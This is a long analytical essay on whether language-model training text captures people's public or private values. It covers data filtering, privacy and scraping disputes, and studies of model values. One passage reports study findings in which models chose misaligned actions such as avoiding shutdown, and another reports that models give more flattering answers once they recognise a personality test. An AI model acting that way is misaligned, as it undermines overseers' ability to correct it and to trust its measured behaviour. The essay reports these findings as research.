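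| Kind of page | All pages | With a complaint | Kept | Kept, with a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 500 | 50 | 100 | 10 |
| Personal posts | 500 | 200 | 20 | 8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 250 (25%) | 120 | 18 (15%) |

The share of complaints falls by 10 percentage points, as the formula predicts: (0.018 − 0.12 × 0.25) / 0.12 = −0.10. Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that the developers disliked complaints. To check this, a researcher would have to rate pages before and after each step and compare pages of the same kind. None of the audits described above did this.

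The closest evidence is a study of political content by Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They used language models to classify samples from several training sets. Dolma 3 had 1.77 left-leaning pages for every right-leaning one. Dolmino 3, a more heavily filtered set for a later stage of training, had 1.66. RefinedWeb, whose developers used rules but no quality classifier, had 2.27. The positions expressed on eight policy issues were similar across the sets, which suggests that differences in filtering have little effect on political balance. But the sets also draw on different sources, and Ceron and colleagues did not examine an unfiltered crawl, so filtering could have shifted all the sets in the same direction.

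Such a shift might matter, since the positions in the training sets correlated at 0.88 with those the models expressed, though this doesn't prove that the text caused the models' positions. Removing text can also make little difference. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), filtering out discussion of AI had little further effect on models' measured personality traits when developers had already added text that showed AI behaving well.

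So the claim that filters select for publicly approved values is too broad. Quality classifiers mostly select for usefulness and topic, and their effect on values is largely unmeasured. The claim fits word lists and toxicity filters better, because developers use them to remove what many people find offensive. But even these filters depend more on wording than on values. If one reply to the office worker's question contains a listed word, a developer who drops every page with such words will lose the whole thread, including the polite explanation of the law. The reply that calls her manager a thief contains no listed word, so it would pass if it were on its own page.

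## AI developers as readers whom writers did not imagine

Suppose the office worker slept badly that year and joined a public support forum for people with insomnia. Under a pen name, she wrote that she lay awake worrying about work and had started taking her mother's sleeping pills. She was writing for other people who couldn't sleep. Years later, an AI developer copied the whole forum with a scraper, a program that extracts text from web pages, and trained a language model on it.

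The developer is an unintended reader, like the man who scrolled back through her old posts, but the developer's scraper copied every thread, while he read only a few posts. He might also have replied or pressed "like", and then she would have known about him. The developer gives her no such sign and keeps a copy, so deleting her post does not remove it from the training data. The model may then repeat parts of it to people who have never heard of the forum. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that recovered a person's full name, address and phone number from GPT-2. The paper adds that models are especially likely to memorize unusual passages, which are also more likely to be private.

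### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy helps explain what might be wrong with this. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argued that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. Patients tell doctors about their bodies, for example, but needn't tell them their salaries. Privacy in this sense allows a great deal of sharing, but people can violate it even with information someone revealed in public.

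Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes a flow of information by five parameters. The least familiar is the transmission principle, the condition on which information passes from one party to another, such as "in confidence" or "with consent". For the post about sleeping pills, the parameters might be:

| Parameter | On the forum | In training |
|---|---|---|
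| Subject | The office worker and her mother | The same |
| Sender | The office worker | Whoever runs the scraper |
| Recipient | Other people with insomnia | The developer, and perhaps the model's users |
| Type of information | Symptoms, medication, worries about work | The same |
| Transmission principle | Members confide in one another and reply | The developer copies without asking or replying |

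Three of the five have changed, so the training appears to violate contextual integrity. Nissenbaum would therefore presume it is wrong, though good reasons can overcome that presumption. She would next consider the interests of everyone affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the original setting. The model might give good advice to thousands of people who can't sleep. But if members feared exposure and stopped mentioning pills, the forum would become less useful to them, just as medical care gets worse when patients lie to doctors who might pass on what they say.

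The office worker's consent would not be enough, because the post is also about her mother. Brown and colleagues illustrate the same problem with the example of a woman whose friends discuss her divorce in messages she isn't part of. They conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people explicitly intended for fully public use. That rule would allow training on Wikipedia and probably on the plumber's answer about the boiler valve, but not on much of the insomnia forum.

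### Does posting in public give permission?

The opposing view is that people who post on an open page have accepted that anyone may read it. Perplexity, an AI search company that Reddit is suing, takes this view. It accuses Reddit of claiming control over public web pages it doesn't own, according to Punto Informatico's *Reddit contro Perplexity e SerpApi, la causa può proseguire*. Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) warns of companies closing off the open internet and charging for access. Search engines and web archives could hardly have existed if every new kind of reader had needed permission.

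Search engines are a good case for this view. They copy pages without asking each writer, but they send readers to the original, which suits the plumber, who wants people to find his answer. The insomnia post is a harder case, because a search could lead the office worker's sister to it, and she might recognize the story. Unlike a rule that public means public, contextual integrity can treat the two posts differently.

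Academic research also varies in how intrusive it is. Counting how many members mention sleeping pills reveals nothing about the office worker, but quoting her may expose her, since anybody can search for the quotation. *‘Whose context collapse?’* asks whether researchers should regard such data as texts or as people. In a survey of 30 British academics, 22 disagreed that studying public social media data is essentially the same as studying documents.

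The argument that public posts may be used to train models is fairly strong when a model learns only general patterns, because this resembles counting. It is weaker when the model repeats a passage, which is closer to quoting, because permission to read a post does not obviously include permission to repeat it elsewhere without its context.

Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity is also limited, because it is better at identifying what has changed than at deciding whether the change is acceptable. Crawlers had been copying forums for years before today's chatbots existed, so a developer could argue that copying by machines was already one of the web's norms. Nissenbaum accepts that many new practices have no clear precedent, and that established norms may simply suit the powerful.

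### What users say

*Attitudes Toward the Ethics of Research Using Social Media* (Golder, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 17 studies, 12 about social media users and five about researchers, with more than 5,400 participants in total. Opinions ranged from enthusiasm for research that serves the public to the belief that it should not happen at all. Some users thought that there was no privacy online, but many had posted for friends and family without expecting researchers to read it. In one study, researchers who entered chatrooms and announced that they were studying them were kicked out of 63.3% of them. People in some of those chatrooms were objecting to spam rather than to research, so the figure probably overstates the hostility to being studied.

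People's answers depended heavily on who would use the data. Among 132 American students, 56% liked the idea of university researchers using Facebook. But in a British study of 1,250 social media users, 60% said nobody should share individuals' data with third parties such as governments or companies for research.

Williams, Burnap and Sloan (2017), in *Towards an Ethical Framework for Publishing Twitter Data in Social Research*, found a similar difference within one survey. They questioned 564 British Twitter users, of whom about 365 answered the items on concern. Only 16% were quite or very concerned about university researchers using their tweets, compared with 49% about government and 51% about companies. About 80% would expect a researcher to ask before publishing their tweets, and 90% would expect anonymity. The sample was not random and its average age was 25, so these percentages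 may not hold for Twitter users as a whole. The review by Golder and colleagues also includes an earlier report of this survey, so the two sources are not independent.

Two surveys suggest that people want to be asked before platforms train AI on their posts, though neither is strong enough to establish a precise figure. Decision Marketing's *Only 7% of Meta users agree with AI data grab policy* reports almost no support for what Meta was doing. In *Most Internet Users Have Been Fooled by AI-Generated Content Online*, a survey by the consumer website All About Cookies, 72% of people would let platforms train AI on users' posts under certain conditions, the most popular being that users must opt in. Someone could easily give both answers, since Meta did not ask users to opt in.

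People could not have foreseen AI training when they posted online, which is one reason to ask for their consent again. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes that groups of users and non-users decide such questions of consent together. In its scenario about social media images, the group refuses to let companies train AI on old uploads because users did not know the technology might arise when they agreed to the terms.

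### Policies, licences and lawsuits

Most large platforms do not ask users before using their posts to train AI. The Indian Express' *Meta deletes provision after experts flag ‘broad’ scraping permissions for AI training* reports that Elon Musk's company xAI trains its chatbot on public posts on X, and that Meta trains on adults' public posts. Surfshark (2026), a company that sells privacy software, found that Snapchat also uses public data by default and that Reddit gives users no way to opt out. Where a service offers an opt-out, it covers only future use. Cole (2026) explains in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* that people in the European Union and the United Kingdom can, at least for now, object to some of Meta's uses.

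In October 2026, Meta went further and published commercial terms that would have let it use any content from websites linked to business accounts, including to train its products. After protests, it removed the word "train" and postponed the terms. Cole (2026) reports in *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause* that Meta had put them on hold by 5 November.

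Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone, but Digital Camera World's *Is Meta about to scrape photography websites to train AI?* notes that crawlers don't have to obey it. Whoever runs the site also decides what goes in the file, so if the insomnia forum's owner wants to admit crawlers, the office worker can't use robots.txt to keep them away from her post.

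The main lawsuits over scraped posts are also between companies. Reddit, which licenses its users' posts to Google and OpenAI, sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that it had scraped posts without a licence to train Claude. Anthropic argued that these were really copyright claims, which federal law would not let Reddit bring in this form. In September 2026, a San Francisco judge largely rejected that argument (Berg, *Anthropic Can't Shake Reddit's AI Content-Scraping Suit*, 2026). The case is still pending, and the ruling does not decide whether Anthropic is liable (National Law Review, *Terms of Service Just Got Teeth*, 2026).

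Reddit's case against Perplexity concerns posts that scraping companies allegedly collected from Google's search results. Punto Informatico reports that a judge dismissed the claims of unjust enrichment and unfair competition but let the rest proceed. *Data-Scraping Co. Says Reddit Must Face Counterclaims* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that one scraping company argues that the posts belong to Reddit's users and that Reddit is restricting access to them anticompetitively. Both sides claim to respect the writers, but neither outcome would give the writers a say. If Reddit wins, it can go on selling access to their posts, and if it loses, more companies may be able to copy them without paying.

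### Have writers changed what they write?

Whether AI developers may use a post is a separate question from whether they influenced it. If the office worker had never heard of language models when she wrote about the pills, the developers were what Bell calls eavesdroppers and can't have affected her words. Once she knows that developers might copy the forum, they become overhearers, who can affect what she writes.

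People who wrote the older text still had other readers in mind. One Twitter user quoted in the review by Golder and colleagues warned that the user's tweets would give researchers a false picture: "I've never once posted anything negative."

Older text also has no clear end date, because people learn about training at different times. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) quotes a user who had just discovered an agreement under which an AI company had been training on a platform's posts for two years. A researcher who used the agreement's date as the dividing line would misclassify everything this user wrote during those two years.

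The best evidence that people withdraw when they find out AI developers are using their work comes from a study of photographers. In 2020, the stock photo site Unsplash released data on 25,000 nature photos that companies could use to train AI. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon et al., 2024) compared contributors whose photos were in this dataset with those whose photos were not. Contributors in the dataset left the site at a higher rate than usual, and those who stayed active cut their monthly uploads by about 40%. Professionals and successful photographers reacted most strongly. New uploads also became less varied and less novel, mostly because the mix of contributors had changed.

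If writers reacted similarly, public text could express different values even if nobody changed what they said. Suppose that members who care strongly about privacy write 20% of a forum's posts, and that they cut their posting by 40% while everyone else carries on. Their share becomes

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8} \approx 13\%.$$

But photographers may fear that AI will take their customers, and people on an insomnia forum have little reason to share that fear. The photographers also stayed as active on Instagram as before, so they withdrew from one site but not from public view.

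Evidence about text is harder to interpret. *Good Question!* (2026) summarizes research showing that activity on Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions, fell sharply after the release of ChatGPT, while Reddit's programming forums had no comparable drop. If people had mainly been protecting their writing from AI developers, we might expect a drop on Reddit too. A simpler explanation is that programmers began asking ChatGPT instead, and Reddit's stronger social ties gave people another reason to stay. A better test would compare what the same people write before and after they learn that a platform is licensing their posts.

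A few writers have started addressing language models on purpose. In January 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen urged anyone who posts online to "Consider the AIs as part of your audience", in *If You Are Reading This, AI, Please Be Kind*. Marginal Revolution's *Joshua Rothman on the future of reading* (2025) quotes an account of how Cowen began blogging about unremarkable periods of his childhood, such as ages four to seven, so that future AI systems could write a good biography of him. His human readers might not have cared about these posts, so writing for AI changed what he published. Public relations specialists also recommend clear structure and plenty of headings to make chatbots more likely to use a text, according to The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*.

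According to The American Scholar, few people write for AI systems so far, and they would have to be very prolific to affect a corpus of trillions of words. Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs* distinguishes three motives for writing for AI systems: teaching them what the writer knows, persuading them of the writer's beliefs, and helping them recreate the writer later.

The last two motives could make people state their values more openly. Cowen recommends telling AI systems "what upsets you, what you really treasure". Following this advice might produce unusually direct evidence of what a writer cares about, but it would also be calculated authenticity, since Cowen hopes that a fuller picture will attract more interest in future AI versions of the writer. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern suggests writing as the person one would like to become, so that AI systems will remember that person.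 A model trained on the result would learn more about the writer's ideal self than about the self that friends and colleagues know.

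## Whether web text shows public or private values: the argument premise by premise

If language models learn from people's public posts but not from what people tell their friends, they might learn a flattering version of human values. The argument for this has five premises:

1. Writers choose which values to express according to the readers they have in mind.
2. On the open web, those readers favour values that are publicly acceptable.
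3. Crawlers miss most of what people write to readers they trust.
4. Developers' filters keep the kind of text that people approve of.
5. Models learn the values expressed in their training text.

The conclusion is that models learn the values people find presentable, and not the values they hold.

### How well the premises hold up

The first premise is well supported, although the effects are modest. People often respond to an unfriendly audience by keeping quiet, as partisans did in Marie and Petersen's experiments. Koo and colleagues found that the values people expressed in private chats varied across relationships.

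The second premise is too general. It fits the public profiles in Mardin, where relatives and neighbours were watching. But many bloggers imagined they were writing for a few sympathetic readers, and a partisan may win readers' approval by insulting the other side.

The third premise is broadly true, but crawlers also miss the polite messages people send to their families and managers, and they can reach frank posts from throwaway accounts.

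The fourth premise is mostly unproven. Quality classifiers select mainly for usefulness and topic, and researchers have hardly measured what they do to values.

The fifth premise is plausible because the political positions in training sets correlated strongly with those in the models' output. Experiments also show that adding text to a training set can change a model's choices, though not always in the expected direction.

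Even if all five premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because people can sincerely hold the values they present. The office worker may really be proud of her team. The premises support the weaker claim that web text contains people's values in the wrong proportions. To say how wrong the proportions are, we would need to know who posts and who stays silent.

### Why counting posts is not enough

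Suppose that a share *s* of a population holds some value, such as the view that employers should pay for overtime. People who hold it publish a post in favour at a rate *a*, and everyone else publishes a post against it at a rate *b*. The share of posts in favour is then

$$x = \frac{sa}{sa + (1-s)b}.$$

If half the population holds a value, and 20% of those people post about it compared with 5% of the others, 80% of the posts will be in favour. The same is true if 80% of the population holds the value and both groups post at the same rate. Collecting more posts would not solve this identification problem, because both situations would produce the same data.

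Insincere posts make things worse. Each row below describes a different population of 2,000 people:

| Situation | People who hold the value | Everyone else | Posts in favour | Posts against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents tend to keep quiet | 1,000, of whom 200 post | 1,000, of whom 50 post | 200 | 50 |
| Both groups post equally often | 1,600, of whom 200 post | 400, of whom 50 post | 200 | 50 |
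| Some opponents pretend to agree | 1,000, of whom 125 post | 1,000, of whom 125 post, 75 of them insincerely | 200 | 50 |

A developer who trained a model on these 250 posts could not tell from them which population had written them.

If everyone who posts is sincere, we can rearrange the formula to show what is missing:

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{x}{1-x} \times \frac{b}{a}.$$

When 80% of posts are in favour, they outnumber the rest four to one. To work out what share of people hold the value, we then need only the ratio of the posting rates of people who hold it and people who don't, and even a rough estimate would help. If a survey showed that people who hold the value are two to four times as likely to post as everyone else, the true share would lie between 50% and 67%.

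To get this ratio, researchers could ask a random sample of people, including those who never post, what they think about overtime and whether they have written about it online. That would distinguish the first two rows of the table. To detect the pretence in the third row, they would also have to compare people's posts with confidential answers given before posting. Choices that cost people money would be better evidence still. For example, researchers could check whether a man who says that overtime should be paid pays his own cleaner for staying late.

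### Could a model learn the audience effects too?

One objection to the argument is that a language model predicts each word from the words before it, which often contain signs of the audience, rather than learning a single figure such as 80%. A model might learn that people on a professional networking site are proud to stay late at work and that people on an anonymous forum resent it. It would then have learned something about how audiences affect writing, as well as the values in each text.

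*Alignment Pretraining* relies on a similar idea. It defines a model's "alignment prior" as the distribution of good and bad behaviour the model draws from when conditioned to act as a particular persona. On this view, it makes little sense to ask which values a model has learned without specifying the persona.

The objection is right about how models work, but it doesn't solve the identification problem. A model can learn from these posts how writing on the forum differs from writing on the networking site, but not how many of the proud employees are also resentful. This is because nothing links the office worker's two accounts, and people who wrote on neither site left no text to learn from.

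Some public text describes what people hide. Novels tell readers what characters think but don't say, and researchers publish the results of confidential surveys. A model could learn from such text that employees often conceal their resentment. But novelists also have readers to please, and a survey can correct the model's picture of only those subjects the survey covers.

Some evidence suggests that models learn more about people than their public statements. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. They measured how much probability each model gave to participants' actual responses. In the Qwen family, newer base models, trained only to predict text, predicted these responses better than older ones. But many of the tasks had little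 to do with values. In one, participants judged whether strings of letters such as "bunkpunk" were English words.

The researchers also gave the models information about each participant, including age, nationality, education and questionnaire results where available. This hardly improved the predictions for individuals, possibly because a transcript already contains the person's earlier responses, which may be more informative than details such as age.

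In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) told seven chat models to play people of a certain age, sex, education or political orientation, then gave them a 40-item questionnaire on Schwartz's values. They compared the changes in the models' answers with differences between the same groups in the European Social Survey. The two matched only partly in direction, with an average of 0.60 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match.

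The researchers also measured how likely the models were to give particular replies to everyday requests and dilemmas, which human raters had already matched to values. Here the average match was −0.03. The models could imitate how older or more conservative people fill in a questionnaire, but this did not carry over to how they responded to a problem. This counts against the idea that telling a model whom to imitate is enough to make it reproduce people's less public values. But these were chat models, and their assistant training may have suppressed what they had learned about different groups.

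### When reactions reveal a belief

The argument also assumes that a model learns only the values a text openly expresses. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this assumption in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They used six beliefs about oneself from psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory of how thoughts affect mood: that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the opposite of each.

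For each belief, the researchers had GPT-4o write short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the point of view of someone who held it. The reactions almost never named the belief. The researchers then trained a separate version of each of ten models on about 343 reactions written for a single belief.

To test the models, clinicians wrote 96 new situations, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. The main analysis used 60 of these, which asked about matters the training prompts had not covered, such as what the person would do next or why something had happened. Before training, the models chose the reply for a given belief 16.7% of the time on average, as they would by chance. Afterwards, they chose the reply for the belief they had been trained on 31% to 41% of the time, depending on the model. Training on reactions from which the belief was harder to guess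 had a smaller effect overall, but about the same proportion of the effect carried over to the new questions.

The models' behaviour also changed. On factual questions that both versions of a model could answer correctly, the version trained on reactions from an incapable person chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the version trained on reactions from a capable person.

This suggests that a model can learn a belief the writer never states. If the office worker never writes that she feels undervalued, but reacts to small events online as an undervalued person would, a model might learn something of that belief from her reactions. Removing "unpaid as usual" from one post would then hide less than she thought.

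The experiment does not show that models recover what writers really believe. GPT-4o was not a person who felt worthless; it wrote every reaction in the experiment to play a part. The models learned the belief that best fitted the text, whether or not anybody held it. If the office worker consistently writes as though she were content with her job, a model could learn contentment from her in the same way.

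The experiment also differs from pretraining because each version of the model learned from the reactions of one imaginary person, not from millions of writers at once. Mixing in reactions that reflected a second belief weakened the effect. Most of the training presented the reactions as the model's own replies, whereas web pages contain other people's words. When Wu and colleagues presented the same sentences as a man's thoughts, entries in a diary-like record or examples on a worksheet, between half and about four fifths of the effect remained. That makes some effect from web text plausible. But the experiment tested beliefs about the self, and nobody has shown that values such as benevolence or power spread in the same way.

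### Whether later training matters more

Most people only ever use chat models, which developers make by training a base model further on example conversations and then usually on judgements about which of two replies is better. If this later training determines the values a chat model displays, the web text may matter less than the argument implies.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked this process in Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. At intervals during training, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

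When Bhatia and colleagues trained a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first 9% of training. When trained on Alpaca instead, a set of machine-written tasks and answers, the same model became 15 points more likely to support immigration and hardly more neutral. The researchers suggest that the neutrality came from GPT-3.5, which wrote the replies in WildChat and tended to avoid taking sides.

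Training on judgements usually had less effect on the values models expressed, because the better and worse replies in the standard dataset expressed similar values. There were exceptions, including one method that raised support on climate change by 27 points, more than Alpaca had moved support for immigration.

A chatbot's stance on immigration can depend on which of two datasets its developers used, and the people who wrote about immigration on the web may have had little influence on that stance. This is a serious objection to applying the argument to chatbots, but it leaves open what base models learn.

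The best reply comes from *Alignment Pretraining*, which trained several models of the same size from scratch. It tested each model on questions where an AI assistant had to choose between what its developers would want and a "misaligned" action, such as avoiding being shut down. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. When about 1% of the training text was added documents in which AI systems behaved well, the figure fell to 9%.

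The researchers then gave all the models the same later training. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose misaligned actions 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the added documents. Pretraining text can therefore still affect a model's behavior after later training.

However, a model whose added documents showed AI systems behaving badly ended up choosing fewer misaligned actions than the model trained on ordinary text, although it had chosen slightly more before the later training. Perhaps a model that has learned to recognize bad behaviour is easier to train out of it. The result is a problem for the fifth premise, because a finished model's behaviour doesn't necessarily match the values expressed in its pretraining text. The added text in this experiment was also about AI, and we can't assume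 that posts about overtime or family life would have effects as large.

### Presentable answers from models

Models give socially desirable answers, as we might expect if they had learned presentable values, but it is harder to tell where they learned to do this.

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave a 100-item personality questionnaire to GPT-4 and other models that are now old. When GPT-4 received one item at a time, it scored 3.64 out of 5 for agreeableness and 2.87 for neuroticism. When it received twenty items together, it scored 4.41 and 2.02. Across the five traits, its scores moved an average of 1.20 human standard deviations in the socially desirable direction.

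The likely explanation is that the models can recognize a personality test from a batch of questions. Given just five items, GPT-4 could identify their source more than 90% of the time. It also gave more desirable answers to single items when the researchers told it that they came from such a test. This looks like an audience effect, but all the models had further training after they learned from web text, so the experiment could not show whether the bias came from that text.

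Researchers have since compared models with and without instruction training. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that instruction-trained models scored about half a standard deviation higher in agreeableness than base models, and a full standard deviation lower in neuroticism. Song and colleagues compared four base models with their own instruction-trained versions. On questionnaires, the instruction-trained versions scored higher for prosocial values and traits in 11 of 12 comparisons. When the researchers instead measured how likely the models were to give replies that express those qualities, scores rose in seven comparisons and fell in five.

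The wording of the questionnaire affected the results. In the base models, the value an item was meant to measure explained 42% of the variation in scores, and instruction training raised this to 61%. When the researchers rewrote the items to make the value less obvious, the figure was 45%. Four pairs of models are too few to be conclusive, but the results suggest that instruction training teaches models to respond well to questions whose purpose is obvious.

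People's prejudices provide another test, because many people hold them and few want to admit them. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, used descriptions of imaginary people that varied many details at once, which helps to hide a survey's purpose from human participants. In one of the four surveys, about 500 Germans imagined being landlords and rated how likely they were to invite each applicant to a viewing. They rated transgender women 0.21 points lower than men on a five-point scale.

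The largest Llama base model behaved much like the human participants, rating transgender women 0.18 points lower. Its instruction-trained version rated them 0.05 points higher. In this case, the model seems to have learned from web text something close to a prejudice that people usually hide, and later training seems to have masked it. But the Mistral base model already rated transgender women 0.17 points higher than men, so the pattern is not general. Base models also gave many unusable answers.

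The instruction-trained models were still biased. Weeber and colleagues tested them with short texts that don't reveal who did something, so the correct answer is that one can't tell. When the models wrongly picked someone, they tended to pick the person who fitted the stereotype. Instruction training reduced this tendency in both Qwen models tested with and without it, but increased it in Mistral and the smaller Llama model, perhaps because their base versions had answered more haphazardly. The researchers suspect that words such as "trans" trigger favourable answers learned in later training, but they did not examine that training directly.

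Changing the form of the questions can reduce the bias. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) had nine models choose between paired statements that were about equally flattering, so a model could not appear more desirable by agreeing with everything. The answers were much less slanted than on ordinary rating scales, and they still largely matched the models' assigned personalities.

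Presentability does not fully explain the models' answers either. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports that less desirable values such as hedonism are missing from models' answers to direct questions but appear in their responses to indirect prompts. In the eight models that Song and colleagues studied, power ranked higher in the replies than in the questionnaires, as that pattern would predict, but hedonism ranked lower in all eight.

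These comparisons suggest that later training produces a good part of the presentable answers chatbots give. The argument's conclusion may therefore be partly right about chatbots, but for a reason that isn't among its premises. The companies that train chatbots also have an audience, including customers and journalists, whom they have good reason not to offend. Developers can also push models in different directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that instruction training made DeepSeek and Mistral models more likely to follow cultural norms, while Llama and Qwen models became more likely to allow for personal preferences.

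### Is there an audience-free value to find?

Another objection comes from the relational view, which holds that people always express values to somebody, even if only to themselves. If so, the conclusion contrasts presentable values with private ones that don't exist. The office worker is loyal with her manager, cheerful with her mother and bitter with her friend. On this view none of these is her real self, just as no room in Goffman's hotel was backstage for every performance.

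The relational view is right that private text should not automatically count as more truthful. But the office worker may still have values apart from what she expresses to each person. If another firm offers her a job, she has to make a single decision, whatever she tells her friend and her manager. She has to weigh how much the money, her colleagues and her mother's peace of mind matter to her, and her decision is evidence of the values she holds.

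Even if the relational view were entirely correct, the argument would hold in a different form. Crawlers would still collect what people express in some relationships and miss what they express in others, so a model would learn much more about how people present themselves to strangers, customers and followers than about how they treat their sisters. The gap would be just as large, though we would no longer describe it as one between public and private selves.

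### The case for public values

The last objection is that the conclusion is true but welcome. It may be better for models to learn the values people are prepared to defend in public than the ones they act on in private. Most of us would not want a machine to copy the prejudice of the imaginary landlords, however sincerely people hold it.

In "Deliberation and Constitution Making" (1998), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster gave a reason to think that publicity improves what people say, which he called the civilizing force of hypocrisy. Someone speaking in public finds it hard to argue openly from self-interest, so he has to give reasons that others could accept. Those reasons then constrain him, because his listeners will notice if he applies them only when it suits him. If a manager defends unpaid overtime by saying that everyone must make sacrifices, his staff can ask what he has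 given up. Even if he was insincere, he then has to make a sacrifice or abandon the argument.

Elster did not think publicity always helps. He compared the American convention of 1787, which met behind closed doors, with the French assembly that began debating before spectators in 1789. Secrecy helped the Americans bargain over their interests, but it also let them reason calmly and change their minds, while French speakers often played to the crowd.

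His mechanism also requires an audience that demands impartial reasons and can reply. A partisan whose followers enjoy insults has no such audience, and neither does a company whose web page nobody can comment on. Writers who want the approval of an audience with narrow standards will express narrow values.

The objection is also stronger for some purposes than for others. Public values may be a reasonable guide to how a machine should treat strangers, but they are a poor guide to what people need, because people often leave their needs out of what they post. For example, a developer who wanted to know whether unpaid overtime makes people miserable would learn little from a professional networking site.

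Finally, someone may post a value in public that she could not defend to everybody. The office worker's public post makes staying late look admirable, and no one asked her to justify it. The principle that employers should pay for the hours people work is easier to defend to everybody, but she expressed it only on a forum where nobody knew her name.
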